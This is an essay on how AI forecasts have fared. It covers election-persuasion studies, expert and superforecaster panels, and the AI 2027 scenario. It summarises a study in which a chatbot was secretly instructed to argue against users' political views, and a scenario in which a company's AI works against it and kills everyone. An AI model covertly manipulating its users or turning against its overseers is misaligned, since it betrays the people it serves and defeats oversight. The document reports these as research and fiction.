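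The safeguards probably prevented some fakes, but the forecast that they would flood the 2024 elections was mostly wrong. Labels and disclosure rules impose fairly little burden, so adopting them could be reasonable even if a flood was unlikely. A much more reliable forecast would have been needed to justify banning whole categories of political speech.

### Was the warning early?

Several of the feared tactics appeared in later elections. Before Germany's vote in February 2025, researchers uncovered a Russian-linked network of websites carrying AI-generated disinformation, Just Security reports. In October 2025, a fake news broadcast falsely claimed that Ireland's presidential election had been cancelled, according to the training company AI CERTs. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) also describes attempts to reduce turnout, fakes that were harder to debunk, and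 people planting false material for chatbots to repeat. These incidents show that the tools have improved and that more people are willing to misuse them, but not that AI changed a result or that its share of misinformation has grown since 2024.

There is stronger evidence that chatbots can change people's minds in conversation, a different danger from deepfakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had predicted more powerful AI propaganda in 2021. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

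AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers by 7 pence.

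Speed seems to explain most of AI's lead. The AI sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later.

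Those participants had agreed to take part in a study and have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

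The open conversation shifted attitudes toward basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered any mention of it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because users with more openings for the subject encountered more arguments but their attitudes shifted no further. Passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

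Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Both choices probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Their estimate of 1 point has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so they can't rule out an effect that would decide a close election.

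The two experiments' results are compatible because a chatbot's effect on an election depends on both how many voters it reaches and how well it argues. If one voter in twenty had an open conversation like the one about basic income just before voting on it, the result would shift by about 1 point (0.05 × 21). If the conversations took place many months earlier and their effect faded as much as it did in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 0.15 points would remain. An opposing campaign could also use AI to push the other way. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

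The 2024 warnings about AI's power to persuade were early, but there is still little evidence for their claim about election results. Safeguards have not kept up as the threat has changed. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (June 2026), 24 organisations complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes, and asked companies to recommit to the Munich accord. But the accord's definition of deceptive content would not cover a chatbot that argues for a policy in text. Velez and colleagues instead suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers have become more political.

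## Panels of experts and superforecasters, and how they have scored

People who warned about the 2024 elections rarely gave a probability or said what would prove them wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, asks forecasters for numerical forecasts on questions with rules for resolution. One group answered 172 questions in 2022, and another has answered new ones roughly every month since mid-2025. Enough questions have resolved to show where such groups tend to be wrong.

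### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process meant to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who were right about the next few years held distinctive views about the rest of the century.

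By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, standard sets of problems for testing AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Forecasters also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened and the Brier score it implies. For example, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95.

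| AI result | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

A forecaster who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. But a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have produced all four failures, so they don't count as four separate ones.

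Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were closer both times. A general tendency among superforecasters to expect slow change would explain why they did worse than the experts on AI and better on climate technology.

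Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters' large errors on AI are consistent with this result because they affected only four questions. Their Brier scores, given above, were worse by about 0.24 on each of those questions, and an advantage of 0.03 on each of the other 34 would have cancelled that out. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

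Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The unlikely events are a partial excuse, because a rule that always gives a rare disaster a 0% chance gets a perfect score in every year without one, while a careful person who says 5% receives a small penalty (0.0025). The rule gets the worst possible score if the disaster happens. Slow trends are no excuse, since forecasters could easily have extended them too.

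Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians were probably more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence is weak, and they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Medians help because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose the true value is 10 and five people guess 2, 6, 9, 15 and 30. They are wrong by 7.6 on average, but their median, 9, is wrong by only 1. If they all guess too low, at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, their average error is 6 and their median, 4, is also wrong by 6. Combining forecasts removes scatter but not a shared mistake, and most participants in 2022 seem to have shared the mistake of expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

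### Whom to trust about the long run

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see whose forecasts of human extinction were right, so they hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would identify people whose long-run forecasts deserved more weight. If the most accurate participants had given much lower risks than everyone else, for instance, that would have been a reason to believe the lower figures. The Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

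This means a funder can't decide which risk estimate to use by following the most accurate forecasters. Suppose half of 100 forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other half put it at 10%. If the 25 most accurate are also split about evenly, selecting them leaves the funder with the same disagreement in a smaller group.

Some long-run estimates may still be better than others. Thirty-eight questions on assorted subjects measure skill only roughly, so a modest link between scores and long-run estimates could exist without showing up. People could also do well on many of these questions by expecting little to change, but a forecast of existential risk depends on judging whether something unprecedented will happen. Expecting little to change may not help with that judgment, and the AI results suggest that it can make forecasts less accurate.

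More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will show how accurate each group was over eight years, but not over a century.

### The standing panel

The Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and planned to survey it every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The experts were meant to be the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

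The people who joined were less likely than those invited to work at leading AI laboratories (8% compared with 18%) and more likely to have ties to effective altruism (28% compared with 14%), a movement in which many people work on AI risk. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, the main results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a stronger interest in AI among people willing to answer questions about it every month.

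Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. When the answer is a quantity, panellists usually give three numbers. For the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median expert's central forecast was 18%, with a one-in-four chance of 9% or less and a one-in-four chance of more than 28%.

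The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% to do so by 2040. The median forecast for AI's share of American electricity consumption was 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the 2030 share of working hours at 9% or less, and another quarter at 30% or more. Across the panel's questions about quantities, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Experts' professions explained little of the disagreement, and economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists.

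The organisers used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver to rate AI's overall impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as the printing press. Level 10, the highest, is for changes as large as the rise of humans. In 2025, experts gave a 63% chance on average that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040, and the public gave 43%.

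Some questions have no official statistic to settle them, so the organisers will settle them by the panel's own opinion at the time. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of panellists would pick each one in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected the wording. The two claims differ, because a panellist who is sure that exactly 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will.

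### How the panel has changed its mind

The panel answered the question about overall impact again in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 70% at level 8 or above. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

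The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, and on some questions they now expected faster progress than the experts. For example, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

The panel also forecast AGI. The organisers defined it as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected it in 2050 if that happened. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the overall chance of AGI by that year is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it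 reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

Two later surveys covered dangers and benefits. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Futures with rapid progress may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation, so these forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk.

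The same survey shows that a question's wording can fail to capture what people care about. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, though anyone using the forecast to prepare for government intervention would surely have wanted to count it.

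In the tenth survey, held in June and July, panellists forecast growth, health and happiness. The median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% in recent decades. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. Average life satisfaction would hardly change in either case, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. No one can check these forecasts soon, so the case for taking them seriously depends on the panel's accuracy on questions that can be settled earlier.

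### The panel's first results

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compares several of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel in August 2025. He finds the largest errors in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert in 2025 expected AI to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

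Panellists also gave the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had settled one of them by 2025. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, in a survey that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The 20% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.64. The most optimistic quarter of experts, who said 50% or more, score 0.25 or better, and the most pessimistic quarter, who said 10% or less, score 0.81 or worse.

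Other forecasters did worse. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds more open problems.

Relevant information was available when the panel answered. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. In June, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Murphy and colleagues found that experts who gave high probabilities often cited the DeepMind statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate publicity. A different company, OpenAI, published its solution about 20 months after that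 statement. Discounting a company's claims about its own products is normally sensible, but here it led the sceptics to disregard useful evidence.

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%, and the two figures may differ because the benchmark's problems change over time. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because there were only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the Institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two.

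Forecasts of AI's performance on software tasks went out of date almost as fast. In the eighth survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, up from 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion in July.

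The forecast for AI at work is harder to score. Experts expected people to use generative AI in 4% of American working hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the panel. Todd puts the 2025 figure at 5.7% and counts the forecast as another underestimate. But the organisers had told panellists that the starting level was 2%, a figure from an early draft of a study. A later version of the study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who answered 4% were therefore predicting that use would double. If the midpoint is right and the figures are comparable, use rose by about 40%, so the panel underestimated the level but overestimated the growth. The 2025 figure also lies within the 2024 range, so it is hard to say how much use grew.

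### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

A separate survey of 421 people who follow AI closely recruited them mainly through social media and the newsletter of an organisation called AI Digest. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this turning out extremely badly above 10%. The research group Epoch AI published the comparison of their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The starting values for the benchmarks below include scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which was released during the survey.

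| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
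| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. They were almost exactly right about two, too low on two and too high on one, and a no-change forecast would have done far worse on four of the five. They may have known the field better than the 2022 participants, but they also had an easier task because they were forecasting only about a year ahead. The panel's 75% for FrontierMath was for more than five years ahead, and a small error in the rate of progress grows over that time.

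Their revenue forecast was much worse. Many participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting value was out of date, with an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true starting value, at the end of 2024, at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting value. The old figure explains about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold.

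People also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons forecast, where many had doubted that a chatbot could give novices meaningful help.

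As in the 2022 tournament, forecasting accuracy didn't show whose view of the future was right. Participants who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. This can happen because people who expect the same scores next year may disagree completely about how much those scores matter.

### Did forecasters underestimate AI but not its effects?

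Todd argues that over the previous 18 months almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress, but most people correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. If that pattern continues, governments should expect new capabilities earlier than the experts predict, but should not expect the economy to change as quickly.

There is good evidence for the first half of the pattern, but it may not last. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that many forecasters in early 2025, unsure whether to expect the faster rate or the older one, guessed somewhere in between. Todd also thinks people misread low scores. If a system's score rises from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it will soon reach 16%, but someone who counts percentage points will expect 6% next. Both mistakes would make nearly every long-range forecast too low. They are also easy to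 correct, and Todd reports having corrected them by the end of 2025. Anyone who now adds a few years' progress to the panel's median risks correcting the same error twice. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

Todd's personal record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range Todd gave, and the other two forecasts were much too low. If those ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel usually asks, about half of the results would be expected to fall outside them even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

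According to Todd, company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. This scoring is generous because leaders choose which predictions to make and often word them loosely, whereas panellists must answer precise questions that someone else has written. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and nobody has rules for deciding whether it did.

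Forecasters have so far been right that little would change in the economy within a year or two, but they deserve little credit for it, because a forecast of no change nearly always works for GDP and employment over so short a period. People who think AI will eventually transform the economy made the same prediction as people who think it never will, so its success doesn't show which group is right. The panel's economic forecasts that could help settle this are mostly for 2030 or later. For example, the median expert predicts that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States will grow by 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the recent trend.

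Revenue depends on customers deciding to pay for AI as well as on what AI can do, so the revenue forecasts underestimated both adoption and capability. But more revenue doesn't necessarily mean that many more people use AI at work. Heavy users such as programmers could account for much of it by spending more, which would fit with the slower growth in working hours. The survey of 2025 forecasts also included one question about how society would respond. It covered public concern, which the enthusiasts overestimated by so much that a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

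For now, a laboratory deciding when its safeguards must be ready should plan around the early end of the panel's range. In 2025, that meant planning around the quarter of experts who gave at least a 50% chance of a Millennium Prize Problem being solved by 2030. Being ready too soon wastes some money, while being late leaves a dangerous capability without safeguards. The panel's record can't yet give a labour ministry equivalent guidance, because two years with little change in employment are consistent with both a large disruption later and none at all.

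## The AI 2027 scenario and its readers in government

Panellists answer separate questions, so readers have to imagine how their forecasts would fit together. A scenario's author lays out one way they could. The best-known example, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and described how AI might take over AI research and surpass people at nearly everything before the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Many readers took the scenario seriously because Kokotajlo had written a similar one four years earlier, and much of it had come true.

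### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities for these events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the post, but many of its claims are specific enough to check.

| Type | Prediction | Outcome |
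|---|---|---|
| Technical | Text predictors become chatbots, then assistants that act on the web | Happened, roughly on schedule |
| Technical | By 2025, running models for longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger | Happened |
| Technical | The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| Technical | AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and training on games produces good agents | AI played Diplomacy well in 2022; companies trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research instead |
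| Technical | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Political | The US restricts chip exports to China by 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| Political | AI propaganda becomes widespread and powerful | Far less than Kokotajlo feared |
| Political | The internet splits into ideological territories by 2026, including a separate Christian one | Did not happen |
| Political | Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election (a passing remark) | Donald Trump won |

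Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the post's technical forecasts held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo's explanation is that AI capabilities have followed fairly steady trends, so a forecaster could do well by extrapolating them and believing the result even when it sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no similar trend for predicting how voters will respond to an AI accident.

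Kokotajlo's propaganda forecast also extended a trend, and it shows how this method fails when the trend reverses. In 2021, he thought that technology companies were moderating political discussion in ways that favoured the left. He expected them to use AI to do more of it, and conservatives to build their own internet in response. Instead, the companies became less willing to intervene, and some of them ended up supporting Trump, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

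The split between technical and political forecasts has exceptions. The political prediction about export controls came true early, and the technical one about chip factories failed. Collier suggested that forecasters who are bullish about AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo accepted this for chip factories but not in general, and said he had slightly underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI.

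Kokotajlo also thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the years right. The post benefits from a selection effect too, since people would probably have forgotten it if it had been wrong. Still, few others wrote anything as detailed in 2021, and he had challenged critics to produce a more accurate story from the same year.

### How the authors built AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method for *AI 2027*, with a larger team. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

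The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027, then the rest of its research. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything.

AI 2027 took many of its dates from quantitative models. Its forecast for the automation of coding starts with METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, projects how fast that length will grow, and estimates how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers. The scenario puts that replacement in March 2027. It also includes estimates of computing power. For example, OpenBrain's first big model takes 4 × 10²⁷ calculations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4.

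The weakest part of the coding forecast is using task length to predict when AI could replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any would be. People also disagree about whether the trend will steepen as AI improves, and different assumptions give very different dates.

Most of the drama comes from the next step, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. For example, four advances might each take human researchers two years. If AI doubles the speed of research during the first, and the speed doubles again for each of the others, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or less than two years in total instead of eight. If the multipliers are instead 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, the same advances take three and a half years. So a modest disagreement about how much AI helps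 researchers leads to a large disagreement about how long governments would have to respond.

When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less, because projects also include other steps, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If programming takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the project takes 75% as long as before, so progress is only 1.33 times as fast.

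AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, which was written first, OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it but continues because DeepCent is close behind, and AI eventually kills everyone. AI 2027 says its writers weren't aiming for a particular outcome. They then added the "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain stops to fix the problem, to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

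AI 2027 is named for the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive, not their median estimate. The two can differ a lot. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread over later years or never. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027. A story has to set its events in some year, and authors who choose the most likely next development at every step will tend to end up with the most likely year.

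Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and he recalls that his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. But AI 2027 had no note near the top explaining this until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then many readers had understandably taken the year in the title as the forecast.

### How the authors graded it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first year with what happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it is half as fast. As a rough illustration, the scenario had the leading company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it six months after publication, so its pace was about a third of the predicted one.

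Lifland and Kokotajlo got an overall result of about 65% by combining the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI than direct measures of capability.

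That choice is reasonable, but it affects the dates. In the scenario, coding is automated about 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives at about 33 months. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 moves these events to December 2027 and mid-2029, which matches the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo give. Dividing by 0.84 would move them to May 2027 and July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved their dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

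| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months over US rivals |

A mistake in a graph confused one of the most important comparisons between the forecast and actual progress. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model in which coding is automated in March 2027. But the graph the authors had published showed the wrong curve, which rose faster, and actual growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. Anyone checking the forecast against the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind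 schedule, when it was slightly ahead of the model.

Computing power had grown mostly at the pace AI 2027 forecast, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. AI's contribution to research lagged the forecast. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but a randomised trial by METR had found that programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, which implies a much smaller speed-up for research as a whole.

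Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that specialised coding agents would do better than general assistants. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own predictions, and they acknowledge that some of the descriptions were already true in April 2025.

In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. Revenue in particular had kept pace with the scenario, which gave the leading company $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion that July, so at least one of them had more than $50 billion.

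*AI 2027* also made a political prediction for 2026, and it failed. In the summary, China realises that it is falling behind and sends all its new AI chips to one enormous data centre, which ends up with 10% of the world's computing power for AI. The scenario has China bringing its laboratories together by the middle of the year, but as Nardo points out, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. A single figure for the pace of progress can't express a mistake like this, because China had taken a different course rather than moving slowly towards the predicted outcome.

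### How the dates moved

The forecasts behind AI 2027 moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Their main milestone also changed, so the dates below aren't strictly comparable. An "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

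| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median 2028, Lifland's 2030 or 2032 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors expect it in 2027 |

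The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April change. In August, Lifland and colleagues introduced a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers rather than on the length of tasks. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means no help, and project the remainder forward using the rate at which it doubles. If programmers now work twice as fast and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast in a year. The forecast dates barely changed in August.

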